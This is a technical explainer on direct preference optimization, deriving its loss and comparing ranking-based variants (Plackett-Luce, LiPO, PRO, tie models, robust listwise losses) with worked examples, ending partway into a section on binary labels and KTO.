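# Limits of direct preference optimization: ranked outputs, binary labels, scalar scores and verifiable rewards

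## How DPO works and what its loss can take as input

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt, a better response (the chosen one) and a worse response (the rejected one). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function, which developers can minimize on a stored dataset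 like any other supervised loss.

The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a smaller test on film reviews, the team made preference pairs from a sentiment classifier's scores, so DPO has been used with pairs derived from scores since it was introduced.

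Developers still use DPO, mostly as one stage among several. Lambert gives two examples in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combined DPO with a second offline method. Liquid AI's LFM2 (November 2025) went through a form of DPO before a final pass of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program determines the reward by checking the response, for instance by running unit tests. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not to the best one.

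A lot of feedback doesn't arrive as pairs. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, reward models output numbers, and test suites count passes. People often claim that DPO can't use such feedback, especially verifiable rewards. Whether that is true depends on what the derivation of DPO requires.

### The objective and its exact solution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen this way the model is a policy, written π(y | x). Training starts from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Suppose some function r(x, y) gives each response a reward. RLHF and DPO then share an objective, which is to maximize

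average reward of the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is only accurate near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

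The reward in this objective can come from any source. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the same formula for RLVR, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and reaches the same solution. Any incompatibility between DPO and verifiable rewards must therefore arise at a later step.

The discussion below uses one example throughout, in which four responses to a programming task, A, B, C and D, pass 10, 9, 4 and 0 of its 10 tests. Their scores are therefore 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. A stricter check accepts only programs that pass every test, so it accepts only A. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that these are the only possible responses and that the reference policy gives each a probability of 25%.

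The objective has an exact solution for any reward, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, writes out every line of the algebra. First put the reward and the penalty under one average and divide by −β. Maximizing the objective is then the same as minimizing the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

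The denominator is the reference policy reweighted by reward: each response's probability times a factor that grows with its score. These weights don't add up to one, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total fixes that. The total is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

After the division, the quantity to minimize is the KL divergence between π and the reweighted reference, minus log Z(x). No choice of policy changes log Z(x), because π doesn't appear in it. And a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The optimal policy is therefore the reweighted reference itself:

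π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For the four programs it comes out as follows.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 35.4% | 73.0% |
| B | 0.9 | 25% | 32.1% | 26.8% |
| C | 0.4 | 25% | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| D | 0 | 25% | 13.0% | under 0.01% |

The solution assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network may not be able to represent π_r exactly, which is a possible source of error for every method that aims for π_r, including DPO.

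### From rewards to pairs

The formula gives the policy if one knows the reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

So a response's reward equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The first part is the implicit reward, which DPO assigns to the response. In the example with β = 0.1, Z(x) is about 7,546 and β log Z(x) is about 0.893. Response A's probability rises from 25% to 73%, which gives it an implicit reward of 0.107, and the two parts sum to its score of 1.0.

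Preference data don't contain r, though. They contain choices, and to get from choices to rewards DPO needs a model of how people choose. It uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, the same model that underlies Elo ratings in chess. Each option has a hidden score, and the chance that option 1 wins depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

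Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. If people compared programs in this way, with the test scores as their hidden rewards, they would pick A over B 52.5% of the time and A over D 73.1%.

Now substitute the expression for r. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once in r₁ and once in r₂, and the subtraction removes it. What is left contains only probabilities that a developer can read off the two models. DPO puts the trainable policy in the place of π_r and picks the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, which means minimizing, on average over the dataset,

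−log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The gradient of this loss shows what one update does. For a single pair it is

−β · σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen) ) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where r̂ stands for the implicit reward and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. A step against the gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy has the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to 0 once the policy has separated the two in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters: a version without it could make the model degenerate. Note that the weight depends on the current policy's margin between the two responses, and the only thing the data contribute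 is which of the two was chosen.

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about the data, and it can be false. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. Preferences fit the model if and only if, for any three responses, three log-odds sum to zero: those of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.) Cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, break this condition, but preferences with a consistent order can too. If people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires them to choose A over C about 99% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, no set of scores fits. A bigger network doesn't help, because the model's log-odds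 are differences between scores, which always sum to zero around the three pairs.

This is less of a concern for the programming task, because comparisons based on its real-valued test scores can't form a cycle.

### Why a single scored response is not enough

Suppose a developer has only response A and its score of 1.0. The equation for the reward still holds:

1.0 = β · log-ratio of A + β · log Z(x)

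There is no second response to subtract, so Z(x) stays, and without its value A's score doesn't determine what A's probability should be. With β still at 0.1 and A's reference probability still at 25%, suppose every other response also scores 1.0. Then β log Z(x) is exactly 1.0 and the log-ratio of A should be zero, so training should leave A's probability at 25%. If every other response scores 0 instead, β log Z(x) is about 0.861, and A's probability should rise from 25% to nearly 100%. A's score is the same in both cases, but its target probability changes because Z(x) also depends on the scores of the other responses.

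In the original example, response B passes nine of ten tests, but its implicit reward under the optimal policy is only 0.007 because response A is available and slightly better. The optimal policy therefore gives B almost the same probability as the reference policy does.

Z(x) is easy to compute in a toy world with four responses, but for a language model the sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. One can estimate the sum by sampling, since Z(x) is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that this estimate is unreliable because rare responses with high reward add very large terms to the sum, and a sample either misses them or overweights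 them. They calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs about 10^40 samples.

Test scores can't exceed 1, so the problem is much less severe for the programming task, but it remains. If one response in a thousand passes every test and the rest score 0, the true value of Z(x) at β = 0.1 is about 23, and nearly all of it comes from the passing responses. A developer who draws a hundred samples will see no success nine times in ten, and will then estimate Z(x) at 1.

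Methods for single scored responses need a way around this. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) describes both training a second network to predict β log Z(x) and estimating the partition function from the scored responses in the dataset. A reward with only two values is easier to handle because Z(x) then depends on one unknown, the share of the reference model's responses that pass.

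Pairs don't need the prompt-only term that single scores depend on so heavily, because of what Rafailov and colleagues call equivalence classes of rewards. Two reward functions belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 points to every program's score gives A 6.0 and D 5.0. Every exponential in the formula for π_r grows by the same factor, and so does Z(x), so the optimal policy doesn't change. Bradley-Terry probabilities don't change either, since they depend on differences between scores. Comparisons therefore leave the prompt-only term undetermined, which doesn't matter because the optimal policy doesn't depend on it.

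Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, each class contains exactly one reward that equals β times a log-ratio. For that reward, Z(x) = 1. In the example of the four programs at β = 0.1, it is the test score minus 0.893. A single score is hard to use because converting it into a log-ratio requires knowing the prompt's offset, which is unknown. Subtracting one score from another removes the offset only when both are for the same prompt, because each prompt has its own Z(x).

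This subtraction doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two responses' rewards equals the difference between their implicit rewards whether or not anyone chose between them, so a method could fit that numerical difference directly. DPO's derivation needs two responses to the same prompt to cancel Z(x), and separately needs a model of choice because its data record only which response was preferred.

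### The forms of feedback

Feedback on the four programs could reach a developer in any of these forms.

| Form | What one record holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected | A over D |
| Ranking | several responses to one prompt, in order | A, B, C, D |
| Binary label | one response, marked desirable or undesirable | B, thumbs-up |
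| Scalar reward | one response and a number | B, 0.9 |
| Verifiable reward | one response and the result of a checking program | B, 9 of 10 tests; under the strict check, fail |

The last row overlaps with the two above it because "verifiable" describes where a reward comes from, not its shape. *Humanline* (2025) uses the word for tasks where a program can check correctness, such as mathematical reasoning. The result is often a yes or no, but it can also be a fraction. Matrenok and colleagues, for example, train on LeetCode programming problems and use the share of passed test cases as the reward, which is a real case of the running example. A yes-or-no verdict from a program has the same shape as a thumbs-down from an annoyed user, but the two differ greatly in reliability.

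Scores can be converted into rankings, and rankings into pairs, but the reverse requires new information. A pair labeled only "A over B" doesn't include B's score or indicate whether A was any good.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies DPO variants partly by whether they use point-wise feedback (on one response at a time) or pair-wise feedback, and separately by whether training is offline or online.

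In offline training, the developer collects all responses before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues set DPO up this way, sampling responses from the reference policy, having people label them, and then training on the labeled data. In online training, the current policy produces new responses at every step, and a reward model, a checker or a person scores them immediately. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, put both on one scale using s, the number of training updates between copies of the current weights into the model that generates responses. Online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and anything between is semi-online. They tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

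The DPO loss has no term for where its responses came from, although people tend to describe DPO as an offline method and historically it is one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites work by Tang and colleagues on this confusion: an offline algorithm works, in effect, as an online one if its data stream is continually refreshed.

### Three possible limits

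Matrenok and colleagues make a careful version of a common claim, that DPO and related methods learn from relative signals and cannot fully use the signal from absolute rewards, including verifiable rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues write that DPO can be used with verifiable rewards, and they do this by taking a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The two statements are compatible because a method can use a reward without using all of its signal. Three separate things could limit DPO here, and arguments about the subject often confuse them.

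One limit of DPO is the form of data it accepts. Its loss takes two responses to the same prompt, so it can't use a lone response with a score or a thumbs-up. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) criticizes most DPO-style methods for working on "isolated pairwise comparisons", and *DDO-RM* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that update on pairwise or binary signals from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that suits several responses scored by a verifier. How much this limit matters depends on the data. It hardly affects rankings, since the original DPO paper already derives a version of the loss for them. If a program can check responses, it can check eight for the same prompt, and those that pass can be paired with those that fail, unless all eight get the same result. The limit matters much more for a log of user clicks with one response per prompt, because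 nobody can go back and ask the user about a second response.

A second limit is that DPO data doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. Suppose response A passes one more test than B and ten more than D. The pairs "A over B" and "A over D" get the same label, with A as the chosen response. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, every implicit reward is zero, so both pairs have the same loss (log 2, or about 0.693) and the same weight of one half in the gradient. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, however, the log-ratios of A and B should differ by 1, and those of A and D by 10. In his chapter, Lambert criticizes DPO more generally for giving all pairs equal weight, although annotators and reward models often supply richer labels.

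Comparisons can still carry information about magnitude, however. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as a prediction problem with a label of +1 or −1, for which the best possible predictor returns the log-odds of the preference. If many people compare the programs and choose A over B 52.5% of the time and A over D 73.1% of the time, the log-odds are 0.1 and 1.0, which equal the gaps in score. In principle, then, how often people disagree indicates the size of a gap, but most datasets hold a single label per pair, so the model would have to generalize across similar pairs to learn it. A test suite, by contrast, ranks A above B and D every time, so both log-odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as either margin widens, without ever reaching a minimum.

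The charge against DPO is less clear under the strict check, where B and D both fail and so both have a reward of 0. "A over B" and "A over D" should therefore carry the same label. The strict check discards B's nine passed tests before DPO is applied. When rewards are pass-or-fail, a pair of one pass and one failure loses no information about the size of the gap, because the gap is always 1.

The remaining candidate is training on a fixed set of responses. If the policy starts to produce a new program E, an offline dataset has no pair that includes it. The DPO loss allows this to happen. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. If both are halved, the freed probability must go to responses outside the pair, good or bad. Wills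 and colleagues also note that both responses may lose probability even while their ratio shifts toward the chosen response. Researchers call a drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

Training on fresh samples can change the result even when the loss stays the same. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small example in which the policy depends on one parameter, limited to values between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, while DPO on samples from the current policy reaches 4, where the reward is higher. The example proves that such a gap can exist but doesn't show how common it is in real training. *Humanline* reports that recent work agrees that online training has a higher performance ceiling but takes more compute and time and is less stable.

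This last limit is the easiest of the three to mistake for a property of DPO. Comparing DPO on old responses with GRPO on fresh ones changes both the loss and the data, so if GRPO does better, the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

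## Ranked outputs and the Plackett-Luce form of DPO

Rankings are the easiest feedback to use with DPO after pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss for ranked lists of any length in an appendix to the original paper, but ran no experiments with it. Such lists are common because an annotator who has read a long prompt can rank four responses with little extra reading, and a reward model or test suite can order as many responses as a developer samples.

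### A ranking as a series of choices

The loss uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to any number. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each stage the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its hidden reward. For the four programs, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is

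e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D)) × e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))

If the test scores are the hidden rewards, the three factors are 35.4%, 49.7% and 59.9%, and their product is 10.5%. If all four rewards were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 4.2%.

DPO replaces each reward with β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). Inside an exponential, the added term becomes a factor of Z(x)^β. At the first stage this factor multiplies the numerator and all four terms of the denominator, so it cancels. The same happens at the second stage with three terms and at the third with two. Only the implicit rewards r̂ remain, and the loss for K responses, numbered from best to worst, is

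−Σ_(k=1 to K−1) log [ exp(r̂_k) / Σ_(j=k to K) exp(r̂_j) ]

With two responses there is a single stage, and its probability is exp(r̂₁) / (exp(r̂₁) + exp(r̂₂)), which equals σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂). The negative log of this probability is the ordinary DPO loss. As before, Z(x) cancels only if every response in the list answers the same prompt.

de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, also recover DPO as the two-item case, and they name an assumption that comes with models of this kind, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that the odds of picking A rather than B don't depend on what else is in the list. Suppose someone adds a copy of program B with the variables renamed. The model then lowers the chance that A comes first from 35.4% to 26.8%, although a real judge would probably see the two copies as one option. Lists sampled from one language model often contain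 near-copies, so the assumption can easily fail.

### What each reduction to pairs discards

Developers who have a ranking often cut it into pairs and use ordinary DPO. The choice of pairs changes what the model learns, and the effect appears in the first update. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so with four responses, Plackett-Luce gives each remaining response the same chance of being picked: 1/4 at the first stage, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. A response's weight in the update is 1 if it is picked at one of these stages, or 0 if not, minus its chance of being picked at every stage where it was available. A positive weight raises the response's log-probability and a negative one lowers it. B, ranked second, has a weight of 1 − 1/4 − 1/3, or 0.42.

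| Use of the ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| All six pairs | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Best against each of the others | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Best against worst only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

All the weights are multiplied by β. The relative weights within a row matter, but their overall size matters little because a different learning rate would offset it.

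Using all six pairs keeps the whole order. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their film-review experiment, sampling four completions for each of 25,000 openings and making six pairs from each set. But the loss treats the six labels as separate evidence, even though A over B and B over C already imply A over C. Six independent labels could come out in 64 ways, and 40 of those contain a cycle, which no ranking can produce.

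Pairing the best response with each of the others discards the order among the rest. Program B passes nine of ten tests and D passes none, yet the first update on these pairs pushes both down equally hard. Under Plackett-Luce, the first update pushes B up.

Pairing only the best response with the worst discards B and C, but it is a common choice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses and kept only the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. A developer could also pair only neighbors (A over B, B over C, C over D), which preserves the full order with three pairs. At the start of training, this also gives the responses weights of 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, because B's win over C offsets its loss to A, and likewise for C. B and C affect the update only once the implicit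 rewards have diverged.

None of these weights depends on the test scores. If C passed 89% of a longer test suite instead of 40%, the order and every row of the table would stay the same. The Plackett-Luce weights differ by 0.33 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 1 between C and D, but these gaps come from positions in the list. In the exact solution at β = 0.1, the log-ratios of the same neighbors should differ by 1, 5 and 4. Because a test suite ranks the outputs consistently, the Plackett-Luce loss, like the pair loss, keeps falling as the margins widen.

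Discarding the gaps between scores is sometimes reasonable. De Vries and colleagues argue that when an AI agent works through a long task, its final score can be noisy and hard to compare across tasks, while the relative order of several attempts is often more reliable. A score is much less noisy when it counts the tests a program passes, such as nine out of ten, and in that case keeping only the order loses useful information.

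### Methods that add scores or positions to the ranking

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrow from learning to rank, the field that trains search engines to order documents. They point out that existing losses treat a list with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their method, LiPO-λ, keeps the DPO loss on every pair but multiplies it by a weight taken from an older search algorithm called LambdaRank:

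weight of a pair = | gain₁ − gain₂ | × | 1/discount₁ − 1/discount₂ |

The gain of a response is 2^score − 1, and its discount is log(1 + position), where position is its rank when the responses are sorted by their current implicit rewards. Search engineers measure the quality of a ranked list by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the sum of each item's gain divided by its discount. The weight of a pair is how much the DCG would change if the two responses swapped places, so it is large when their scores are far apart and when one of them is near the top. Once the policy orders the four programs correctly, A over D has about 11.5 times the weight of A over B.

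This weighting brings score gaps back into training, but they only affect how strongly training pushes each pair apart, not how large the margin should become. The loss for A over B has a small weight, yet it keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a loss that fitted the numerical gap would reach its minimum at the margin that matches the gap.

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, on Reddit summaries and on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. For each prompt they sampled eight responses and had an 11-billion-parameter model compare them. LiPO-λ did best on both tasks, and Plackett-Luce DPO did no better than ordinary DPO trained on all pairs. LiPO-λ's lead was clearest in the human evaluation, where raters shown three summaries picked the one from LiPO-λ 40% of the time, against 19% for all-pairs DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce DPO. For dialogue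 the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. In the remaining cases the raters had no clear favorite.

Liu and colleagues also tried fitting each response's implicit reward directly to its own score, without comparing responses. According to the reward model, the resulting summaries beat the dataset's target summaries only 49% of the time, compared with 89% for all-pairs DPO. The researchers conclude that preference information is critical. Another likely reason for the poor result is the missing prompt term β log Z(x). Their scores average 0.5 and they set β to 0.05, so the fit requires an average log-ratio of 10. A typical response would then have to be about 22,000 times more probable than under the reference policy, which is generally impossible because probabilities must sum to one.

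Preference ranking optimization (PRO) came earlier and departs further from DPO. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu et al., 2023) uses the same chain of choices as Plackett-Luce, but scores a response by its average log-probability per token and leaves out the reference policy. It adds supervised training on the best response to keep the text fluent. Without a reference policy, PRO has no log-ratio, so it doesn't aim at the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Liu and colleagues also label their Plackett-Luce baseline "PRO", but it uses DPO's log-ratios, so its results don't apply to the original method.

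Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored the outputs with a reward model that they hadn't used in training. With the original two responses per prompt, PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. Adding a third response from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, put DPO slightly ahead, at 59.3 to 58.7. When the third response came from ChatGPT, PRO led by 68.0 to 64.1. The ranking loss can't explain PRO's lead with two responses, because a ranking of two is just a single pairwise comparison. The lead must come from the different way PRO scores responses or from its supervised term. Adding the ChatGPT responses improved both methods by more than the largest gap between them, so the quality of the responses mattered more than the choice between these two losses.

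The plain PRO loss does not account for score gaps either, and the team proposed a variant that scales each comparison by the difference between the two reward-model scores. They report a significant improvement when training without the supervised term and a smaller one with it.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, train directly on a smoothed version of normalized DCG instead of on pairs. Normalized DCG is DCG divided by its highest possible value for the list. It depends on the sorted order of the responses, and a tiny change in an implicit reward either leaves that order as it was or flips it suddenly, so the metric has no useful gradient. The method replaces the sorted order with a table of probabilities that each response occupies each position, and these change smoothly. They later renamed the approach permutative preference alignment.

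Zhao and colleagues' dataset has eight scored responses per prompt, and they compare several ways of using them. The table below combines their results with those of Liu and colleagues. Each number is a win rate in percent against a fixed baseline, judged by a language model. Zhao and colleagues' numbers are averages of four such tests.

| Experiment | Best against worst | All pairs | Plackett-Luce | Proposed method |
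|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, summaries, T5-large | – | 67.1 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, dialogue, T5-large | – | 44.8 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, human rankings of three, T5-large | – | 25.5 | 23.5 | 27.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2-0.5B | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 60.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 78.3 | 79.4 | 80.9 |

The largest difference by far is in the last row, between using one pair per prompt and using all pairs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the worst response in a list is often so bad that the model learns little from a comparison with it, and that a larger pool of rejected responses reduces this problem. Pairing the best response with each of the others averaged 79.2 on Mistral-7B, about as good as using all pairs. Discarding the order among the losers therefore did not measurably lower the average, despite the odd treatment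 of B in the running example.

The proposed methods beat all-pairs DPO in every row, but by only one to three points, and each team tested its own method. Some of the margins are also uncertain. The experiment with human rankings had 155 validation prompts, so its 1.6-point lead amounts to two or three prompts. That lead also isn't evidence for using score gaps, because the annotators gave only an order, which Liu and colleagues converted into evenly spaced scores of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17.

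Two further results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that precise scores matter less than one might expect. Replacing the exponential gain with the raw score made little difference, and performance tended to fall when their smooth metric followed the true one more closely. They attribute the drop to the fact that a list often contains several good responses with similar scores, and enforcing a strict order among them can make some of them less likely.

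### Ties

A full ranking cannot represent two equally good responses, which a pass-or-fail check produces constantly. Under the strict check, A passes and the other three programs fail. If a developer ranks the failures in an arbitrary order, such as B, C, D, and applies the Plackett-Luce loss, the first update pushes B up and pushes D down hard, although both failed the same check.

When exactly one response passes, the developer can stop after the first choice. The loss then contains only the probability that A beats the whole list, and the starting weights become 0.75 for A and −0.25 for each failure. Song and colleagues reject this one-stage loss because it ignores the order among the losers, but the losers have no order under the strict check. When several responses pass, it is simpler to use pairs of one pass and one failure. If two of eight programs pass, 12 of the 28 pairs have a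 clear winner and 16 are ties.

Developers usually throw ties away. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO, and they ask whether a different model of choice could use such pairs. One candidate is the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, which assumes that judges can't detect small differences. With d for the difference between two implicit rewards and α for the judge's threshold,

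P(first wins) = σ(d − α), P(second wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The team sets α to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. They also test a 1970 model by Davidson, which derives similar probabilities from different assumptions. *TODO* (2024) also draws on Rao and Kupper's work for training on preferences with three outcomes.

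For a tied pair the loss is −log P(tie), which is lowest when d, the difference between the two implicit rewards, is zero. The implicit rewards are equal at the start of training, so the pair has no effect then. If later updates move them apart, the loss pushes them back together. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, responses with equal rewards have equal log-ratios, so zero is the right target for d when two programs both fail.

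Plain DPO has no such mechanism, because it requires a winner in every pair. To measure the harm, Chen and colleagues trained BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a general multilingual language model, to improve its translations. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, in which the slightly better one counted as the winner. They ran a similar test on summaries with Pythia-2.8B. Adding tied pairs to the training data made plain DPO perform worse at almost every distance from the reference policy, and all of the best models were trained on clear pairs alone.

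The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions could include the same ties without this loss of performance. The models also stayed closer to the reference policy, as one would expect if many training pairs discourage changes to a ratio. This removes a drawback of including ties, but doesn't show that discarding them produces a worse model. The ties in these experiments were also near-ties on a continuous scale, whereas two programs that fail a check can differ far more in quality.

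### Wrong rankings

An order can also be wrong. Annotators are inconsistent, near-ties fall either way, and reward models make mistakes, while the Plackett-Luce loss takes every list at face value. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against the possibility that some share ρ of the probability belongs to a different ranking, and they assume the worst about which one. Their loss is

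(1 − ρ) × loss of the observed ranking + ρ × loss of the worst possible ranking

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's current order. Sorting the responses by implicit reward, lowest first, therefore finds it without searching every possible order, of which there are 40,320 for eight responses. If the policy has learned to order the programs A, B, C, D, the second term is the Plackett-Luce loss for D, C, B, A.

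This term grows as the policy becomes more confident, so it limits the margins. With two responses and ρ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by about 2.2. That target is the same whether one program passes one more test than the other or ten more, so the method protects against overconfidence in the order but still doesn't account for the size of score gaps.

In the team's offline experiments, the correction largely preserved performance when the labels were clean and improved it when they were noisy, most of all when severe noise affected the top of the ranking. In online training, where a reward model ranks new samples, it made longer lists more reliable and improved the ratings from both that reward model and GPT-4. The proof that offline training converges to the best solution covers only log-linear policies, a simplified class that excludes neural language models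 because its parameters act on fixed features of the text.

### Whether ranking is worth its cost

Producing and judging the responses takes most of the effort. Liu and colleagues compare every response with every other one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list length, from one pair for two responses to 28 for eight. A reward model that scores responses one at a time needs only eight evaluations for eight responses, as does a test suite. The choice of loss adds almost no computation, because all-pairs DPO, Plackett-Luce DPO and LiPO-λ use the same eight log-probabilities from the policy and the same eight from the reference, and differ only in a little arithmetic afterwards.

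A developer who can score responses automatically should therefore use more than one pair per prompt. Training on all pairs instead of only the best against the worst gained about 11 points on Mistral-7B, but less than 2 on the much smaller Qwen2 model. The case for the Plackett-Luce loss itself is weak, because it beats all-pairs DPO in only two of the five experiments, one of them by 0.04 points. LambdaRank-style weights have better support and are easy to add.

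The answer is less certain when people do the ranking. Within each of these experiments, the training prompts stayed the same and only the way the responses were used changed, so the results don't show whether the same annotators would have helped more by comparing two responses per prompt on more prompts.

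## Binary labels and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)

Chatbot users usually read one answer and sometimes click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they rarely compare or rank answers. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all ask for this feedback. Safety filters also produce binary labels when they accept or reject an output. A company with a popular product gets thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks through normal use, but it usually has to pay people to compare responses.

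DPO can't use one of these records by itself, because canceling the partition function Z(x) requires a second response to the same prompt. Using the clicks directly requires a loss that takes one response and one label. The best-known is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024).

### Human-aware losses

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than equal gains, about 2.25 times as much for the median person in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles.

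Ethayarajh and colleagues noticed that DPO has a similar structure. Its loss subtracts the implicit reward of the rejected response, which serves as a reference point, from that of the chosen response, then passes the difference through a function that never decreases. They call losses of this form human-aware losses and prove that PPO's clipped loss is also one. The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" software, and they don't claim that such a loss fully captures human behavior.

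A test of whether it matters that a loss is human-aware used seven models, Pythia at 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama at 7 to 30 billion, trained on a mix of three preference datasets. GPT-4 compared their outputs with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. The human-aware losses matched or beat two methods that are not human-aware at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

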